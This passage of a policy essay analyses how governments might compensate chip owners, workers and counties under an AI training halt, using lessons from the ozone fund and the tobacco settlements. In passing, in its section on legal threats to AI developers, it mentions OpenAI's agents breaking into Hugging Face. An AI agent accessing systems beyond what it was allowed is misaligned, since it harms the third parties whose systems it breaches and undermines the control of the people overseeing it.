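Trade restrictions would be a strong threat. Scher estimates that about three factories make the main processors for the world's AI chips, so members could easily cut off new supplies to a country that refused to join. But a country that already had enough chips would also have a strong bargaining position. A small country that kept making CFCs would have done damage roughly in proportion to its output. If supporters of a halt are right about the danger, a single country could undo the whole agreement by training one model, so it could demand much more compensation than joining would cost it.

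### The incremental cost of a model nobody trains

Suppose a country plans to spend $2 billion on a national model. The project has a 50% chance of success, and success would bring benefits worth $6 billion. If the country joins the halt, it can instead license a foreign model, which brings a net benefit of $700 million. Its incremental cost is:

(0.5 × $6 billion − $2 billion) − $0.7 billion = $300 million

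| Chance of success | Expected net benefit of its own model | Incremental cost of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.4 billion | None: the country gains $0.3 billion |
| 50% | $1.0 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 70% | $2.2 billion | $1.5 billion |

The country would claim that its chances were 70%, and nobody could disprove it. The Multilateral Fund can ask an engineer what a new production line costs, but it has no similar way to put a price on a model that doesn't exist. Leaving the model's benefits out of the calculation doesn't work either, because the Fund's rules require it to subtract savings, and the country saves the $2 billion it would have spent on training. That is probably more than all its other costs of joining, so the grant would be zero.

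An AI fund could instead pay for costs that leave an invoice, without subtracting the savings from canceled training. Several of the Multilateral Fund's categories have a plausible equivalent:

| Cost the Multilateral Fund can cover | Equivalent in an AI halt | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Converting factories | Moving chips to monitored sites and setting them up for inference | Owners may include upgrades |
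| Patents and royalties | Licenses for existing models | The few sellers could charge high prices |
| Early closure or idleness | Chips with no lawful work | Most chips could still run inference |
| Retraining | New work for researchers | Rivals outside the agreement may pay more |
| Adapting technology to local conditions | Improving models in local languages | Large projects could break limits on further training |

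Paying these costs would not compensate a country for the independence, prestige or military strength it had hoped to gain. Governments would have to bargain over compensation for those, much as they bargained over a single sum for India's CFC producers.

Detailed rules would also take time. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce HFCs, but the Fund's committee settled the cost guidelines only at its 95th meeting, in December 2024, according to UNEP. HFC production in developing countries still started to fall in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). But those countries had years before their first limits took effect, while an AI halt might start within months, so its members would probably have to agree on first payments before they agreed on how to calculate the rest.

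## Tobacco: payments by the industry and a buyout of growers

Under a settlement in 1998, American cigarette companies began paying state governments for the harm that smoking had done. They also paid the farmers who grew their tobacco, first through a trust fund and later through a levy. The companies recovered most of the cost from smokers, whereas the Montreal Protocol's fund was paid for by taxpayers in rich countries.

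### Why the companies settled

For about 40 years, cigarette companies defeated nearly every lawsuit brought by smokers, often by arguing that people had chosen to smoke. In the mid-1990s, state attorneys general avoided that defense by suing to recover their states' own spending on treating smoking-related illnesses, rather than damages for smokers. They also accused the companies of suppressing research on the dangers of cigarettes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco, Opioids, and Global Settlements* (2019).

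By 1997, 40 attorneys general had sued the tobacco companies. That year, the companies negotiated a proposal to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept federal regulation. In return, they wanted an end to the states' lawsuits and to class actions, and a yearly cap on damages to individual smokers. Only Congress could grant that much protection. A Senate bill raised the payments to $516 billion and removed most of the protection, so the companies withdrew their support and the bill failed.

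In November 1998, the four largest companies reached a narrower deal, the Master Settlement Agreement, with 46 states. They promised to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and accepted limits on advertising. The states dropped their claims, but individual smokers could still sue. The other four states had settled separately for a total of $40 billion.

### Payments that work like a tax

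The California Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement* lists the main base payment for each year, including $4.5 billion in 2000, $8 billion in 2004 and $9 billion a year from 2018 onward, with no end date. The base rises each year by 3% or by the increase in consumer prices, whichever is greater, according to the office's *Tobacco Manufacturers*.

The payment then falls as sales fall. Let V be the number of cigarettes the original companies shipped in the previous year. When V is below the baseline of about 476 billion, the formula in R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company's *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024), an online copy of the text, comes to:

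payment = adjusted base × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − V ÷ 476 billion)]

With inflation at the 3% minimum, the adjusted base for 2020 would be $16.7 billion. If sales had halved, the companies would owe 51% of that, or $8.5 billion, before other deductions. The cost per pack would hardly change, from 70 cents at baseline sales to 72 cents at half that level.

Each company pays in proportion to its current market share, so every extra pack it sells adds to its bill. It can raise prices to cover the cost without losing customers to the other large companies, because they have the same cost. On the day of the signing, the largest companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. At baseline sales, the payments due to the 46 states in 2000 came to about 29 cents a pack, including a temporary extra payment. The separate state settlements and the farmers' trust fund added perhaps 9 cents. The economists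 Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer had already described the failed 1997 proposal as settling lawsuits largely in return for tax increases.

Americans smoked less, as the states had hoped. *The Master Settlement Agreement*, by the National Association of Attorneys General, reports that cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and that regular smoking among high school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019. The settlement caused only part of the decline, since governments also raised tobacco taxes and banned smoking in many public places, and some young people switched to e-cigarettes.

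Company profits held up well. In 1996, the four companies together earned $7.2 billion from American cigarettes, and Philip Morris earned somewhat more than half of that. In 2019, Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, earned about $9 billion from cigarettes and cigars. This was a rise even after inflation, although Altria sold fewer than half as many cigarettes. It had raised prices by much more than the settlement cost. We can't tell what it would have earned without the settlement, because the lawsuits might have bankrupted it.

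The negotiators foresaw that profits might rise while sales fell. If the companies' combined profit exceeds its 1996 level, adjusted for inflation, their discount for lower sales shrinks by about a quarter of the excess. For example, if falling sales would cut the payment by $2 billion but profits are $1 billion above that level, the cut shrinks to about $1.75 billion. An AI levy could include a similar clause, since a halt might let developers earn profits from their current models for longer.

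### Cigarette makers outside the agreement

A company that hadn't signed the agreement could sell cigarettes more cheaply because it owed the states nothing. The agreement gives states a reason to act against such companies. If the signatories' market share falls more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, and economists find that the settlement was a significant cause, the signatories may pay less. Each further point lost, up to 16⅔, reduces the payment by 3%, so a total loss of seven points would cut it by 15%.

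A state can avoid the cut by passing and enforcing a law that removes the advantage of companies outside the agreement. These laws make those companies deposit about 2 cents per cigarette, or 40 cents a pack, in escrow, according to the Nevada Department of Taxation's *Introduction to MSA and Legislation* (2024). The state can draw on the money if it later wins a case against the company. More than 45 companies eventually joined the settlement.

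Florida, one of the four states with separate settlements, had no such law. Florida Senate (2011) reports that the original companies' share of the national market had fallen to about 84%, which significantly reduced the state's payments, and that companies outside the settlement had a price advantage in Florida. An AI levy that covered only the leading American developers would have the same weakness, because customers could switch to a foreign company's service or run an openly available model on rented chips. Collecting the levy from data centers instead of developers would cover more of this use, at least in countries that joined the agreement.

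### Borrowing against future smoking

Many states and counties got their money early by selling the right to future payments to a separate public body, which funded the purchase by selling *tobacco bonds* to investors. Washington State, for instance, sold 29.2% of its future payments in 2002, according to a bond document from its Tobacco Settlement Authority.

Repayment of the bonds depends on how many cigarettes people buy. Suppose a state would receive $100 million a year at constant sales and prices, and inflation adds 3% a year. In the twentieth year, it receives about $122 million if sales fall by 2% a year, but only $82 million if they fall by 4% a year. The payments could then be too small to repay bonds designed for the slower decline.

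That eventually happened in Nassau County, New York. *Tobacco bonds see first default after Nassau County skips principal payment* (Lerner, 2026) reported in June that the county's tobacco corporation would have to restructure its debt to survive. Tobacco bonds were already among the year's worst-performing municipal bonds, according to *Uneasy investors ponder stressed tobacco bond market after default* (Lerner, 2026). In *Why tobacco bond investors must look beyond headline default risk*, Lipton (2026) expected further isolated defaults but no general collapse.

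A government that sells its payments outright transfers the risk to bondholders, so it loses less when people stop smoking. But most states kept some of their payments, and a few promised to help repay the bonds, so they still depended on cigarette sales. At a hearing in 1999, a legislator asked whether the money would disappear if virtually everyone quit, and Heidi Heitkamp, North Dakota's attorney general, said it would, according to a committee record from North Dakota Legislature (1999).

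This dependence affected how the states behaved. In 2003, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion over its "light" cigarettes and to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company warned that it might miss its next settlement payment. More than 30 attorneys general, whose states had sued the industry only a few years earlier, asked the court to reduce the bond.

States could also spend the money on anything. In fiscal year 2026, they budgeted only 3.4% of their $21.7 billion in settlement payments and tobacco taxes to help people quit tobacco or never start, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*.

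AI revenue could create the same conflict. If a government had borrowed $20 billion against a levy on AI services, it would have a reason to let companies train a better model when customers lost interest in the old ones. A government that owned shares in AI companies would have a similar reason.

### Buying out the growers

Starting in 1938, the federal government limited the amount of tobacco that farmers could sell. A *quota* was the right to sell a certain number of pounds at a supported price, and an owner who no longer farmed could rent it to someone who did. By the 1990s the system was failing. *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End* (Capehart 2005) explains that high prices reduced demand for American tobacco, which led the government to cut quotas further. Quotas for the two main types, flue-cured and burley, fell by about half between 1996 and 2004.

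The 1998 settlement raised cigarette prices, which made matters worse for growers. It required the companies to address this harm, so in 1999 they agreed to pay $5.15 billion over 12 years into a trust fund for growers and quota owners. In 2004, Congress ended quotas and price supports and replaced the trust fund with a larger buyout. *Tobacco Quota Buyout* (Womach 2005) estimates that this canceled $2.6 billion of the companies' remaining payments to the fund.

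The buyout paid quota owners $7 for each pound of quota they had in 2002. Active growers received $3 for each pound of quota they farmed, whether they owned or rented it, provided they grew tobacco in all three years from 2002 to 2004. Suppose a farmer owned 10,000 pounds of quota and rented another 20,000 from a neighbor:

(10,000 × $7) + (30,000 × $3) = $160,000

The neighbor received $140,000 without growing anything. Both received their money in ten yearly installments. Altogether, owners were due about $6.7 billion and growers $2.9 billion. The law allowed up to $10.14 billion in total because it also covered losses on unsold tobacco.

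Congress charged the cost of the buyout to manufacturers and importers of tobacco products, mostly cigarettes, according to their market share. The charge came to about 5 cents a pack. Brown (2013), in *The End of the Tobacco Transition Payment Program*, thinks the companies probably passed much of it on to smokers.

The 1998 settlement roughly fixed the charge per pack, so the states received less when people smoked less. The buyout levy had to raise a fixed total, which meant that the charge per pack rose as sales fell. If cigarette sales had halved, the levy would have doubled to about 10 cents a pack and the farmers would have received the same amount.

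This made the payments safe enough to sell. By 2012, recipients had sold about a third of them to financial institutions. In the early years, sellers often got 83% of the remaining total as a lump sum, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 4%. If buyers had wanted 10% because the money depended on an uncertain industry, the same nine payments would have sold for only 64%. The payments still carried some political risk. In 2013, the White House budget office decided to cut the last installment by up to 7.2%, although tobacco companies were funding it. Brown reported that congressional offices expected to reverse the cut.

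### Who got the money, and what they did next

Most of the money went to people who didn't farm tobacco. Womach estimated that about 358,000 landlords and 57,000 growers qualified. The buyout paid nothing to hired farmworkers who owned no quota and had no crop of their own, and the law included no money for community assistance.

Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra (2009), in *The Post-Buyout Experience*, found that $7 a pound equaled 16 years of average rent for flue-cured quota and 21 years for burley. Whether that was too generous depends on what the quota would have earned without the buyout. At an interest rate of 4%, ten annual payments of 70 cents were worth about $5.70 at the start. Flue-cured quota that earned 44 cents a year forever would have been worth about $11. But if the government had kept cutting quotas as fast as it had since 1996, the same rent would have been worth only $3.80.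 The true value was probably between the two, because rents per pound had been rising as quota became scarce.

Many growers had stayed in business because they expected a buyout. *Policy Reform in the Tobacco Industry* (Foreman and McBride, 2011) reports that 63% of flue-cured growers and 56% of burley growers stopped growing tobacco in the first year after the buyout. Owners of unprofitable chips might likewise keep them if they expected the government to buy them. Congress passed the buyout law in October 2004 but based payments on 2002 quotas, which at least prevented people from acquiring more quota to collect more money.

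Brown says that most growers near retirement age used the money to retire immediately. Others repaid debt, tried new crops or expanded, and some of those who expanded later failed. He had little hard data on how growers spent it. The number of tobacco farms fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007, though part of the drop reflects a change in who counted as a tobacco farmer.

The remaining farms grew larger and more efficient. Average flue-cured acreage per farm rose from 32 to 84 acres in three years. Kirwan, Uchida and White (2012), in *Aggregate and Farm-Level Productivity Growth in Tobacco*, found that the productivity of Kentucky's tobacco farms rose by 44% between 2002 and 2007. The buyout ended quotas, but it did not end tobacco farming, and it was never meant to. Dohlman and colleagues also describe two programs that paid growers to give up some or all of their production:

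| Program | Payment | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2004 | $7 a pound to quota owners and $3 to growers, over ten years | None; recipients could keep growing tobacco | Most growers quit, but flue-cured acreage had nearly recovered by 2008 |
| Maryland, 2000 to 2004 | $1 a pound each year for ten years | Give up tobacco permanently and farm something else for ten years | About 85% of the 990 eligible farmers joined |
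| Canada, 2005 | Whatever the grower had bid, if the government accepted | Give up quota | Demand kept falling, and growers asked for another buyout |

Maryland used money from the 1998 settlement to fund its buyout. If a farmer sold the farm within the ten years, the sale contract had to forbid the buyer to grow tobacco there for the rest of that time. A government that compensated chip owners would need a similar rule, or an owner could take the payment and sell the chips to someone outside the agreement.

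### Is there a similar legal threat to AI developers?

The cigarette companies settled because they faced lawsuits that might have ruined them. AI developers have also faced expensive lawsuits, but none of the best-known ones has threatened to ruin them. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue reached that amount about every eight days. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers who used their chatbots. These cases could lead to large payments and safer products, but they give the companies little reason to stop training models.

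The states that sued tobacco companies could seek the costs of treating patients because they had already paid them. Supporters of an AI halt mainly fear a catastrophe that has not happened, and courts rarely award damages for a risk alone. If the catastrophe did happen, the damage might far exceed what any developer could pay.

A smaller disaster could make the threat credible. If criminals used an AI model to shut down hospitals, states would have costs to recover, though the developer could blame the criminals. The developer would have a weaker defense if its own agents caused the damage, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even then, a settlement might come too late to help anyone through a sudden halt. The tobacco companies signed more than four years after Mississippi filed the first state lawsuit.

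Developers might still accept a deal in return for protection from future lawsuits, which the cigarette companies sought in 1997. The public would lose a lot by granting it, because the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to be careful. But a settlement can also do things that a law can't easily do. The attorneys general note that their agreement restricts tobacco companies in some ways that federal regulators cannot, and that the companies can't challenge those terms as unconstitutional. An AI developer that agreed to publish its research would similarly have trouble claiming later that the government had taken its trade secrets.

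Congress funded the 2004 buyout by imposing a levy on tobacco companies, without needing a lawsuit. It could also impose a levy on AI companies, but they might not have enough revenue to pay it.

### Could inference revenue bear a levy?

Anthropic's figures suggest it could pay something. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue of $16.8 billion exceeded its computing and infrastructure expense by about $7 billion. Subtracting roughly $1.7 billion for employees leaves about $5.3 billion for other costs, taxes and profit. A 1% levy on that quarter's revenue would take $168 million. A halt would also reduce spending on training and probably lower the rent on chips.

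Competition could shrink that margin, because many businesses can switch to a cheaper AI model, whereas smokers are often addicted and loyal to a brand. Without new models, the leading developers would gradually lose their lead over other developers and might have to cut prices. By the third year, they could struggle to pay a levy that seemed affordable in the first.

It's also doubtful that AI customers would bear the levy as smokers did. When a tax makes cigarettes less profitable, companies can make fewer of them, and the price rises. After a halt, the chips would already have been made. In the earlier model, rents fall from $1.00 to 53 cents, the highest price at which customers will rent all the available chips. If the government then charges 5 cents, customers still pay 53 cents in total and the chip owners keep 48.

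In the short run, a levy on inference could take money from the same chip owners it was supposed to compensate. Customers would bear more of the levy later, as old chips wore out and companies bought fewer new ones. The levy makes more sense for compensating electricians and counties, whose losses are much smaller than chip owners'.

The strictest kind of halt, in which inspectors order data centers to shut down, would leave little to tax. Inference revenue would collapse just as workers and lenders needed help. The tobacco programs did not have this problem because smoking remained legal.

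## Designing compensation for an AI halt

Published proposals contain only parts of a compensation scheme for AI. The Substack post *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. It suggests buying out the companies and paying people who hand over unregistered chips, "perhaps with a big mark-up". Under Plan A, governments would slow growth with tradable limits on computing and pay the proceeds to citizens, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) also proposes a market in AI computation, but to reward efficiency and help smaller companies.

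The scheme below combines these ideas with methods from the coal, ozone and tobacco programs. Its dates, percentages and amounts are illustrative, and nobody has proposed them.

### Who would qualify

A government that compensates companies per chip needs a list of chips, which Plan A would create. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that companies that buy AI chips would have to register with the government, accept inspections and get permission to resell. Officials could then pay only for chips whose serial numbers are on the register, not for chips companies said they had planned to buy.

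Compensation should go to whoever bears the loss, which is the tenant until the lease ends and the owner afterward. Laboratories sign most of the four- and five-year leases, according to SemiAnalysis, so they would receive much of the early compensation. Shareholders and lenders would get nothing directly, since paying them too would cover the same loss twice. The scheme also would not cover the profits a developer expected from a model it never trained.

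The cutoff date could matter more than any other choice. Hyperscalers invested about twice as much in 2026 as in 2025, and newer equipment has lost less of its value. On the earlier assumptions, equipment installed in 2026 would make up about 72% of the value of their AI equipment at the end of that year. Moving the cutoff from the end of 2026 to the end of 2025 would therefore remove about that share of their claims. A fair cutoff might be the day a legislative committee first approved a halt, provided that legislators chose that date afterward. Orders that a buyer could still cancel wouldn't count.

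### Measuring the loss when prices keep changing

For each eligible chip, the government could pay part of the rent lost in each period:

payment = share covered × (rent without the halt − actual rent) × hours

AI chips lose much of their value while officials are still calculating compensation, which was hardly a problem with coal plants. Yearly payments avoid it. For example, a two-year-old chip that cost $30,000 and has a five-year life would be worth $18,000 without a halt. If a halt lowers rents by 47%, its owner loses $8,460 over the next three years. If officials take a year to appraise the chip and then compare its value with and without the halt, they find a loss of only $5,640, because they miss the $2,820 of rent the owner has already lost. If they use a price list from a year before the halt, they pay $11,280.

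Rents also move for reasons unrelated to a halt. SemiAnalysis reports that a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. In early September the hourly price on one trading platform reached $3.28, up 22% in a month, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* ("AI chip shortage makes even Nvidia's old H100 scarce; rent up 22%"). By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. These sources measure rent in different ways, but if a government had set a fixed payment based on rents in one of those months, it would probably have looked wrong a few months later.

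Share prices would be a worse guide to chip owners' losses than rents. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) ("Nvidia's share price halves while rents for old chips rise 60%") reported on November 22 that Nvidia's shares had fallen by almost half since October, while H100 rents had risen by nearly 60% in a year. An official who looked at the shares would have concluded that chip owners were suffering heavy losses, when most were earning more than they had a year earlier.

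Silicon Data publishes several daily price indices, including the *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, and also sells forecasts of chip rents. A government could measure chip owners' losses by comparing a forecast made before the halt with a current index of actual rents. The measured loss would depend on which index it used. The advertised H100 price that EconoTimes reported in October, which came from only 36 listings, was 79 cents an hour above the transaction price. With a 47% fall in rents, using the advertised price would add about $325 million a year to the measured loss on 100,000 chips. Companies would also have a reason to manipulate an index that determined their compensation. Since most rentals are private contracts of six months or longer, officials would do better to require owners to report those contracts and to use public indices as a check.

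### Six ways to help

The yearly payment would go to owners and tenants of eligible chips. A government could use the first four instruments in the table instead of the payment or alongside it. The last two would help workers and counties. The dollar figures are for the one-gigawatt campus.

| Instrument | Cost | Overpayment | Moral hazard | Speed | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse auction for chips | High: $9 billion to $12 billion | Low with many bidders, high with few | Low if only chips from before the cutoff qualify | Slow | None if the government destroys the chips |
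| Payments to keep chips idle | High every year | Large if rents fall after the contract | Owners keep chips they would have scrapped | Fast | Chips can restart at once, for better or worse |
| Tradable rights to resume training | Little cash | Large if the rights become scarce | Holders lobby for an early restart | Fast | Good only if the rights can lapse |
| Loan guarantees | Low unless borrowers fail | Lenders keep interest they charged for the risk | High if lenders expect guarantees in advance | Very fast | Guarantees end with the loans |
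| Wage insurance and research grants | Low | Some goes to people who would have found good work anyway | Low | Weeks to months | Easy to phase out |
| Grants to host regions | Low | Large if based on forecasts | Counties may borrow too freely | Fast | Easy to phase out |

### Buying chips or leaving them idle

In a reverse auction, an owner would want at least what a chip could still earn from inference. If the halt lowers the value of the campus's equipment from $16.8 billion to between $8.8 billion and $12.2 billion, the government would have to pay about that reduced value to buy it. Covering half the loss would cost only $2.3 billion to $4 billion. Buyouts are also most expensive when the halt hurts owners least, because their chips keep more of their value. An auction is therefore a poor way to compensate people, but it makes sense if a government wants to remove the chips.

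Competition would also be weaker than you would expect from the number of chips, because a company that owned many could profit by selling some to the government and renting out the others at a higher price. With an elasticity of demand of 1, removing a tenth of the world's chips raises the rent on the rest by 11%. Auctions can also be slow. Germany's seven coal auctions took almost three years.

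Paying more than the market price is easier to justify for hidden chips, because their owners might otherwise sell them to a secret project. If inspectors have traced 98.5% of all chips, as Plan A aims for, paying three times the market price for the other 1.5% would cost less than 5% of the value of the whole stock. But the offer would have to exclude chips made after it began, or people would buy chips for $20,000 and sell them to the government for $60,000.

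Paying owners to keep chips switched off could cost more than buying them. EconoTimes put the November 2026 rent for a B200 at $9.52 an hour. At 47% below that rent, the campus's 400,000 chips would earn about $17.5 billion a year and use $0.7 billion of electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. An owner would therefore want almost $17 billion to leave the chips idle for one year, about as much as their remaining book value. If rents only covered the decline in book value, the owner might accept $3 billion.

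The government should also subtract any other operating costs the owner saves. The Technology Policy Institute's *Video Now Available* reports the economist Shane Greenstein's estimate of nearly $500 million a year in operating costs for a 150-megawatt site, or about $3.3 billion for a gigawatt. The owner would not save all of this, because an idle site would still need guards and some maintenance.

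Neither instrument helps users, so a government should pay for idleness only where inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing.

### Rights to resume training

A government short of cash could give eligible owners rights to use a fixed amount of computing power for training after the halt. The owners could sell these rights immediately, and developers that expected training to resume would buy them.

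A resumption right's value today depends on whether and when buyers expect the halt to end. At a discount rate of 10%, a right that will be worth $1 billion when training resumes is worth about $580 million today if buyers see a 70% chance of training resuming in two years. It is worth about $116 million if they see a 30% chance of training resuming in ten years. Resumption rights therefore pay owners least in a long halt, when their losses are greatest.

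The rights would also create a group of investors who make money only if training resumes. Some of them would press the government to end the halt early, whether or not that was safe. If the government later made the halt permanent, the holders might sue, as the savings banks did in *Winstar*. The law should therefore state that the rights do not guarantee a date for resuming training and expire worthless if the halt becomes permanent. That would lower their price but leave the government free to decide whether training resumes.

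A government could also auction the rights and use the money to repay what it borrowed for compensation. But buyers might offer little if the halt had no planned end.

### Guarantees for lenders

A loan guarantee costs the government nothing unless a borrower defaults. Suppose the company that owns the campus equipment owes $12 billion, and the halt reduces the equipment's value to $8.8 billion. If the tenant stops paying and the company defaults, its lenders lose $3.2 billion. A guarantee of 80% of that loss would cost taxpayers about $2.6 billion. If the chance of default is 25%, the expected cost is $640 million.

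Such a loan guarantee mainly helps prevent a panic. It doesn't help the owners, whose $4.8 billion stake is lost first. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants the federal government to make clear in advance that it will not tolerate a bailout. Doing so would limit moral hazard before a halt. A government could take this advice and still guarantee a limited set of old loans in an emergency, charging a fee and excluding any signed after the cutoff.

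### Pay for workers and counties

*Wage insurance* pays part of the difference between a person's old wage and a lower wage in a new job. An electrician who goes from $34 an hour at a data center to $24 elsewhere might receive half the difference, or $5 an hour, for two years. Because the payments start only when the electrician finds work, they don't reward staying unemployed. The United States once had such a program for workers aged 50 or over who lost their jobs to foreign competition.

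Research grants would go to a much smaller group. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their treaty would restrict. Grants of $300,000 a year to 10,000 of them, large enough to compete with some offers from abroad, would cost $3 billion a year.

In regions that host data centers, lost tax revenue is easier to measure than lost prosperity. Marginal Revolution's *Data centers are good* (2026) quotes a study by Fernando Alvarez, David Argente, Joyce Chow and Diana Van Patten, which found that data center growth raised local employment, house prices and electricity prices. Officials could not easily combine these effects into one net figure.

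A grant should replace tax revenue that a county was already receiving, not revenue it hoped to receive. If the county had borrowed because of a signed agreement, the grant might also cover the shortfall in its repayments ($4.4 million a year in the earlier example).

### A surge in training after the halt

Chips that a halt leaves idle or moves to inference could return to training when it ends. This is called a *compute overhang*. These chips may become more dangerous even as their market value falls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. If methods kept improving at that rate during a three-year halt, each chip could then do as much useful training as 27 could before.

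In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a laboratory that, at full speed, takes 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%, a figure from the AI Futures Project. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. After a year's pause, the laboratory could therefore follow its original research path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it still used half, it would advance much faster.

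The faster restart can make the laboratory safer. A 12-month pause at the start of this period lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if the laboratory learns nothing about safety during the pause. This is because the laboratory spends an extra year at a fairly safe level and then less time at the more dangerous ones. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe, because the laboratory waits with a more dangerous model.

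This result depends on each advance in capability being equally dangerous at any speed. Gan acknowledges that a fast restart could add risk if hurried advances are more dangerous. The AI Futures Project and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have warned about this. I think engineers would probably test a new model less carefully if the next one were only weeks away.

A growing stock of chips also makes a halt more expensive to monitor while it is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. At first, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret training to catch up. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have more chips. The other country would then have less time to notice and respond, so both would have to spend more on monitoring.

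With the numbers in the model, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one country after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also do verified safety research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. These results are illustrative, not forecasts, but they affect how a government should spend its money. Cheaper inspections and grants for safety research might extend the agreement, while paying for idle chips would not.

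Compensation should also not encourage anyone to add chips, which is another reason to pay nothing for those ordered after the cutoff. Payments for older chips could depend on the chips staying in monitored sites. Scher and colleagues discuss going further by decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them. A country that then broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can keep using today's models. A government that expected a halt of several decades might reasonably choose to buy and destroy some chips, despite the cost.

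### Ending the payments

Somebody has to decide when a halt ends. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan describes how governments would watch each other's computing but includes no procedure for making decisions. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest conditions for lifting restrictions, including a record of several years in which researchers have successfully solved alignment problems and an established consensus that their methods work.

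*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades. A compensation law therefore needs rules for both an orderly end and a sudden one. In both cases, payments for lost rent would stop on the day training became lawful again, and owners would keep what they had received. Workers would continue to receive wage insurance for the rest of their two years, since ending a halt doesn't immediately restore their old jobs.

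If the halt ended in an orderly way, the government could release resumption rights gradually to limit the surge in training. For example, if it released a tenth of them every three months, the amount of computing used for training would take more than two years to return to its former level. An agency could stop the releases if a new model failed its safety tests. Owners would dislike the delay, but it would not give them a new claim, because the gradual schedule would be part of the right they had received.

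### A budget for one campus

The one-gigawatt campus from the earlier example shows what such a scheme might cost. It includes yearly payments for lost rent, wage insurance, research grants and a grant to the county, but no auctions, idle payments or guarantees. Most of the inputs are assumptions:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment value without a halt | $16.8 billion, with three years of life left | Book value in the campus example |
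| Loss if the halt outlasts the equipment | $4.6 billion to $8 billion | Earlier model, with an elasticity of 2 or 1 |
| Loss in a one-year pause | A third of that | Assumes rents recover as soon as the pause ends |
| Equipment ordered before the cutoff | 80% | Assumed |
| Share of the loss covered | 50% | Assumed |
| Builders who lose premium pay | 4,000, at $20,000 a year each | Peak workforce in El Paso and Indeed's pay premium; assumes all of them lose it |
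| Wage insurance | Half of the lost pay, for up to two years | Assumed |
| Research grants | 200 people at $300,000 a year, for up to three years | Assumed |
| County revenue lost | $50 million a year | Assumed; about what Loudoun's tax would raise on $2.4 billion of new servers |
| County grant | All of the loss in the first year, falling by a fifth of that amount each year | Assumed |

In the worst case, the owner loses $8 billion. The government ignores the 20% of the equipment ordered after the cutoff and pays half of the rest:

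$8 billion × 0.8 × 0.5 = $3.2 billion

| Cost | One-year pause | Indefinite halt |
|---|---|---|
| Lost rent | $610 million to $1,070 million | $1,840 million to $3,200 million |
| Wage insurance | $40 million | $80 million |
| Research grants | $60 million | $180 million |
| County grant | $50 million | $150 million |
| Total | $760 million to $1,220 million | $2,250 million to $3,610 million |

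An indefinite halt costs only about three times as much as a one-year pause, because the existing equipment would wear out after three years anyway. Workers and the county receive between 11% and 20% of the compensation.

If companies cut their orders for new chips during the indefinite halt and rents recovered within a year, the owner's loss would be about $1.3 billion instead of $8 billion, as in the earlier estimate. Yearly payments would then add up to about $520 million, and a government that had paid $3.2 billion in advance would have overpaid by about $2.7 billion.

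The campus's loss could also be larger. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates from one frontier laboratory's accounts that at least 73% of its computing expense is not for serving paying customers. If that share were typical of the whole market and all of it counted as training, the same model would put the loss at $7.7 billion to $11.9 billion. The whole market probably devotes much less to training.

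The model also assumes that all the freed chips can serve customers. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its computing "a single, fungible pool" but also warns that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. The scheme could pay owners half of the full rent for chips they had offered at the market price without finding customers.

The cost of the equipment is uncertain too. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* assumes $80,500 for each of Nvidia's next-generation chips and the equipment around it. At 3.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a one-gigawatt campus would hold about 278,000 chips, and its equipment would cost $22.4 billion. With buildings and power, the campus would cost about $40 billion, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion. But the equipment would cost a fifth less than the $28 billion assumed here, and the payments for lost rent would fall by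 the same proportion.

Under the earlier estimate, the largest hyperscalers would lose $80 billion to $320 billion on their equipment. If the same rules applied to all of that equipment, they would receive $32 billion to $128 billion. With a cutoff at the end of 2025, they would receive only about $11 billion to $45 billion.

### What levy would pay for it?

HardverFokusz.hu's estimate of revenue from a gigawatt of AI computing was $40 billion a year. Assume that the campus earns half of that from inference during a halt, since prices would fall. The levy needed is then:

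levy rate = cost of the scheme ÷ (yearly inference revenue × years of collection)

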